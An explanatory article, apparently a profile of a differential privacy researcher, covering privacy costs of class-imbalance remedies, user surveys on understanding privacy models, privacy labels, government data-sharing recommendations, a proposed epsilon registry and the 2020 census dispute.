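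Cummings worked with Lucas Rosenblatt of New York University, Yuliia Lut, Eitan Turok and Marco Avella-Medina on how to handle class imbalance, which arises when one of the answers a model has to predict is much rarer than the other. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted their paper in 2025. If 3% of posts are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 97% accurate. The results bear on fairness only indirectly, because a class is not the same as a demographic group, but in medicine the rare class may be the patients with a disease.

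The usual remedies for class imbalance are bad for privacy. The simplest is to copy the rare records until the classes are the same size. With 900 healthy patients and 100 sick ones, each sick patient's record has to appear nine times, which weakens the privacy guarantee from ε to 9ε.

A more refined method, SMOTE, creates new records by blending a rare record with one of its nearest neighbours, so one person's record can affect many new ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues bound how many using a result from geometry, the maximum number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size. That maximum is six in two dimensions and 12 in three, and it grows exponentially as dimensions are added. In their example, with 10,000 records and 25 columns, using SMOTE before an algorithm run at ε = 1 weakens the overall privacy guarantee to about ε = 213.

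In a 2023 talk at New York University, *Maintaining Privacy of the Minority without Ignoring It*, Cummings presented a private version of SMOTE as the solution. In the 2024 paper, she and her coauthors recommended other methods.

They also rejected earlier researchers' claim that bagging is private by nature because of its random sampling. Bagging trains several models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Under the privacy formulas for bagging, making δ smaller than one over the number of records would require all the models together to train on less than one record.

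One of the two remaining approaches is to create private synthetic data with equal numbers of common and rare cases and train an ordinary model on it. The other is to make errors on rare cases count for more during private training. The experiments compared four private methods on eight small datasets, in which the common class was between 8.6 and 130 times as large as the rare one. Epsilon ranged from 0.05 to 5. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4. Recall is the share of rare cases that a model finds, and worst-class accuracy is the lower of its accuracies on the two classes.

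| Private method | Recall | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced synthetic data, then XGBoost (a decision-tree method) | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Logistic regression, rare cases weighted | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Neural network, rare cases weighted | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Synthetic data came first on seven of the eight measures, all except recall. The neural network came last on seven. Rosenblatt and colleagues think there were too few rare cases for it to learn from. Clipping may also have hurt its results, since it comes after the weighting and can cancel the extra weight.

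Synthetic data did much better here than in ContinuousBench, but the task was easier. The largest dataset had 11,183 records and none had more than 32 columns, so the generator had far less to capture than a language model does. Generating the data still took more than 50 hours of computing, and the method becomes impractical as columns are added.

Other experiments have found no conflict between privacy and fairness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which privately fine-tuned image classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and the differences between demographic groups were no larger. This suggests that private training is less likely to hurt minorities when it reduces accuracy only slightly.

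Random noise can even make decisions fairer. *Improving fairness and privacy in selection problems* considers an employer or college with a limited number of places. A model scores the applicants, and a private mechanism then chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. This can achieve perfect equal opportunity with a slight loss of accuracy. At an epsilon of zero, every applicant would have the same chance.

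Fairness also depends on which data the noise protects. If a decision is differentially private with respect to someone's race, it must be almost equally likely whatever their race is, which directly limits discrimination. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) develops this idea into a fairness guarantee, but warns that protecting a person's other data can make decisions less fair.

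## What do users expect of privacy, and what part does she play in policy?

People deciding whether to share their medical history need to know who could see the raw records. In the central model of differential privacy, staff at the organisation collecting the records can see them, as can anyone who breaks into its computers. Cummings has helped run surveys on whether people understand this, and her policy writing draws on those surveys.

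### What people think they are getting

For the 2021 paper that was runner-up at CCS, Cummings and colleagues surveyed 2,424 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Each respondent imagined one of two situations. In the first, a friend asks bank employees to enter their salaries and job titles on a website that will publish general figures about pay. In the second, a doctor asks a patient to share her medical records with a research non-profit.

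The first survey, of 1,216 people, left out differential privacy. The researchers listed six ways the information could get out and asked respondents which ones they would want to understand before sharing it. Respondents then read a randomly chosen risk for each one they picked: none, the same as the chance of a stranger getting into their bank account in the next year, or higher. Finally, they said whether they would share the information.

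| Who might learn the information | Respondents who cared | Odds of sharing at "no risk", relative to "higher risk" | Does the central model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60.3% | 1.97 | No |
| The organisation collecting it | 55.3% | 1.61 | No |
| Hackers | 52.1% | 2.97 | No |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | 1.23 (not significant) | No |
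| Readers of published charts | 40.8% | 1.48 (not significant) | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | 2.07 | No |

An odds ratio of 3 would raise the proportion of a group willing to share data from 50% to 75%. The local model prevents all six leaks, because the organisation never holds the true data. The central model, in its ordinary form, prevents only the leak through charts, which ranked fifth among people's worries. Promising that charts were safe made no clear difference to sharing, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Cummings and colleagues suspect that people see charts and analysts as part of what they agreed to.

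For the second survey, the researchers collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and condensed them into six short ones. One called it the "gold standard", another mentioned that Apple and Uber use it, and a third said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". Most of the 76 did not specify whether the system used the central or the local model, so the six did not either.

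Another 1,208 people read one of the six descriptions, or none, and judged which leaks could happen. Every description made people more confident that at least one leak could not happen. The "almost no risk" description had the widest effect. It multiplied the odds of believing that hackers could not get the data by 2.6, and it also made people more confident that police, analysts and other organisations could not. All four beliefs are correct for the local model but false for an ordinary central system.

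Cummings and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. But 18 of the 36 comparisons between descriptions and leaks were significant, and chance alone would produce about two, so the general pattern looks reliable.

None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. Earlier work by Xiong and colleagues had found that differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive information, but they used longer descriptions and dropped respondents who twice failed to understand them. The 2021 paper attributes the lack of effect to a mismatch between the descriptions and people's concerns, since someone who worries about third parties gets little reassurance from a sentence about Apple. That explanation fits the results, but the second survey can't confirm it because it did not record which leaks each person cared about.

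### Explaining the central and local models

The 2021 paper suggested a privacy label like the nutrition labels on food. Cummings and both her 2021 coauthors were on the team that designed and tested one in *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024). The team started with 24 interviews, in which people tried out labels, metaphors and diagrams.

The diagrams did worst. Five of the eight people who saw one called it confusing. Two of the four who saw the central version said its "privacy barrier" would stop hackers, although the drawing showed hackers on the same side of the barrier as the raw data. Some participants did better with their own comparisons. One compared differential privacy to an egg. If it turned out to be rotten, she couldn't blame the chicken, because she didn't know which chicken had laid it.

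In March 2023 the team surveyed 698 people about the medical scenario. The final label has a row for each of five viewers, such as hackers or police with a court order, and shows what that viewer could see with and without the protection. People who saw any explanation that included the label answered about one more question out of five correctly than people who saw the best text from earlier research. Explanations without the label brought no significant improvement.

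The label more or less gives the answers to those five questions, so some improvement was inevitable. Smart and colleagues admit this, but reply that the questions are the right test if people need to know who can see their data.

How well people thought they understood bore little relation to how many questions they answered correctly. A description of the process combined with a metaphor about data wearing a "disguise" made people feel better informed without improving their scores. People also got about 1.2 fewer answers right under the local model, because they expected less protection than it gives.

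The label alone did not increase trust in the non-profit, but the label with a short explanation of how the noise works nearly doubled the odds of a higher trust rating. Smart and colleagues take this as a reason to combine the two. I would want to see this result repeated, because the effect disappeared when the explanation also included the disguise metaphor. None of the explanations significantly changed people's willingness to share, though people were more willing under the local model. The aim was not to increase sharing, because a patient who fears the police should probably say no to a central system.

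According to the local version of the label, viewers "will not be able to see your information". This is a fair summary if epsilon is small but false if it is very large, so somebody still has to decide which values are small enough.

### What she argues for

Computer scientists have mostly left that decision to whoever deploys the system. Cummings and Sarathy (2024) argue in *Centering Policy and Practice* that research should now turn to such practical questions. By "policy" they mainly mean rules inside organisations, though they hope these rules will also inform public policy.

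Differential privacy covers only the risk from a person's own record, but many people care about their total risk. If census tables let a stranger guess a man's race from his surname, an expert may say that nothing private has leaked, but the man may disagree.

Cummings and Sarathy want frameworks that start from the attacks people fear and then check whether differential privacy stops them. They also ask for:

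- separate explanations for eight audiences, including engineers, lawyers and the people whose data it is
- studies and databases showing what different epsilons do in practice
- better software and visual tools for analysts
- audits of both the algorithms and the decisions behind them

They argue that executives are unlikely to adopt differential privacy for ethical reasons alone, so researchers should present it as good for business.

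They also say when not to use differential privacy. Advertisers may be unable to work with noisy revenue figures, for example. A company can also use the technique to make intrusive data collection look respectable, which they call "privacy washing". The maker of a messaging app that records which GIFs people choose can truthfully claim to add noise, but epsilon does not show whether users had any say in the collection.

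In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Benthall and Cummings (2024) try to connect epsilon to social norms. Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the setting. A norm specifies a sender, a receiver, the person the information is about, the kind of information and a condition. For instance, a family doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist if the patient asks for a referral.

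Benthall and Cummings add a sixth item, the "transmission property", which describes how the data is technically processed as it flows, for example "in the local model with ε = 1/2, using randomised response". People can then argue that a flow is acceptable at one epsilon and unacceptable at another, a distinction the original five items did not cover. The framework does not determine the value of epsilon, and Benthall and Cummings leave that choice for particular settings to future work.

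Her most direct advice to government is a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. In *Increasing Responsible Data Sharing Capacity throughout Government* (March 13, 2025), Cummings, Hod and colleagues recommend wider use of "privacy-enhancing technologies". These include differential privacy and secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multiparty computation to measure pay gaps across employers.

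The memo has six recommendations:

1. NIST should write a step-by-step guide to deciding whether to use these technologies, and which.
2. The White House budget office should make agencies follow it each time they share data.
3. The budget office should publish an inventory of uses and an annual report.
4. The U.S. DOGE Service should create a "Responsible Data Sharing Corps" of experts to help other agencies.
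5. Corps members should spend 20% of their time on training.
6. One-year fellowships should bring in people from universities and industry.

An agency could follow the guide and decide against all of these technologies, as long as it wrote down why. That seems sensible, but the second recommendation could mean a lot of paperwork. The government's data site has more than 300,000 datasets, according to the memo, which includes no cost estimate for the plan. The guide would also have to allow for people changing their behaviour in response to a privacy rule, as they do in her lender model.

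### A public list of epsilons

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry", where organisations could see what others had chosen. They published the idea in the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, of which Cummings is now managing editor. She and 14 co-authors wrote a plan to build it, which NIST released as a draft in September 2025.

*A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary database under NIST's control. Each entry would describe one real system and fall into one of three tiers. Tier 1 covers the basics, such as who publishes the data and why. Tier 2 adds epsilon, whether the model is central or local, and whether the guarantee covers a person, a household or another unit, such as one day of a person's activity. Tier 3 adds the noise, the software and the reasons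 for each choice. The tiers reflect how much information about a system is public, not how good the system is.

A steering committee would set direction and an editorial board would check entries. The draft's rules for the board need work, because they allow as few as three members but require at least six to be present for any decision.

Engineers already copy the few epsilons they can find, so a fuller list would be an improvement. Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection. It could also push them towards weaker protection, if most entries have a large epsilon and newcomers treat that as normal. Because entry is voluntary, an organisation with an embarrassingly large epsilon can choose not to list it.

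OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, already hosts a version of the registry, which had more than 30 entries in December 2025. But the NIST plan was still under revision in March 2026 in response to public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources* (2026).

### The census dispute

The U.S. Census Bureau must publish figures detailed enough for drawing electoral districts, but the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person. Before 2020, it relied on swapping, which means exchanging some people's or households' details in the data before counting. The Bureau did not reveal how much it had changed, so people treated the counts as exact. Benthall and Cummings recount that the Bureau's own researchers later found that most Americans could be re-identified from the published figures despite the swapping. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential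 privacy and published the details of its method.

Many people who used the data objected. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) describes a backlash in the press and academic journals. Part of the worry was about small places and minorities. The hospital's noise at ε = 0.1 could cause an error of 30, which is nearly a third of a village of 100. The Bureau's method is more complicated, but small counts are still the most exposed to error, and census counts affect federal funding and voting rights. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) cites a study whose title includes the claim that the 2020 method "introduces disproportionate discrepancies for rural and non-White populations".

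One reply is that census figures were never exact. Swapping also distorted them, as do editing and other errors. Nanayakkara and Hullman advise policymakers to compare the added noise with these errors before judging it. Cummings and Sarathy point out that such comparisons reassure only people who already know the old data had errors.

Cummings and Sarathy also argue that accuracy depends on privacy. Non-citizens, victims of domestic violence and tenants in overcrowded flats may avoid the census if they don't trust it, and the count then misses the groups that critics worry about. This is plausible, but her 2021 survey is some evidence against it, since descriptions of differential privacy did not make people more willing to share. Distrust could still reduce responses even if differential privacy doesn't restore them.

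Cummings and Sarathy say that openness about how to divide the privacy budget made it harder to consult tribal communities, because more accuracy for one group means less for another.

Benthall and Cummings cite research suggesting that swapping can't deliver both accuracy and privacy, and say that differential privacy does prevent identification if epsilon is "reasonably small", but they don't say which method suits the census. They report that practitioners have preferred values from 1 to 8. The 2020 census figure is 19.61. In the worst case, and ignoring δ, that lets one person's record multiply the probability of a result by up to about 330 million. The real protection may be much better, but the formal guarantee is weak, and the Bureau accepted it in exchange for less noise.

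### The census committee and other roles

Cummings served on the Census Scientific Advisory Committee, according to her profile at the Federation of American Scientists. The Census Bureau's *Census Scientific Advisory Committee (CSAC)* (2025) states that the Commerce Secretary decided the committee had fulfilled its purpose and ended it, effective February 28, 2025.

Many of its members continued without the government, meeting online on September 18, 2025 under their former chair, Barbara Entwisle. They unanimously approved 26 recommendations in three hours. Government Executive's *Census advisory committee meets despite Trump administration nixing it* lists the subjects as the confidentiality of census responses, privacy when agencies share data, and a new dataset on who is exposed to environmental hazards. The first two are close to Cummings's work, but the article does not mention her,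 and the recommendations came from the group as a whole. The Bureau, asked for comment, said it takes public feedback through the *Federal Register*. Entwisle said the group might meet again in March 2026.

The federation's profile also lists Cummings as a fellow of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights. Her role at SaTML involves more machine learning, but her policy papers are about privacy. The March 2025 memo mentions AI mainly as a reason for urgency, because AI "relies on increasingly large datasets".
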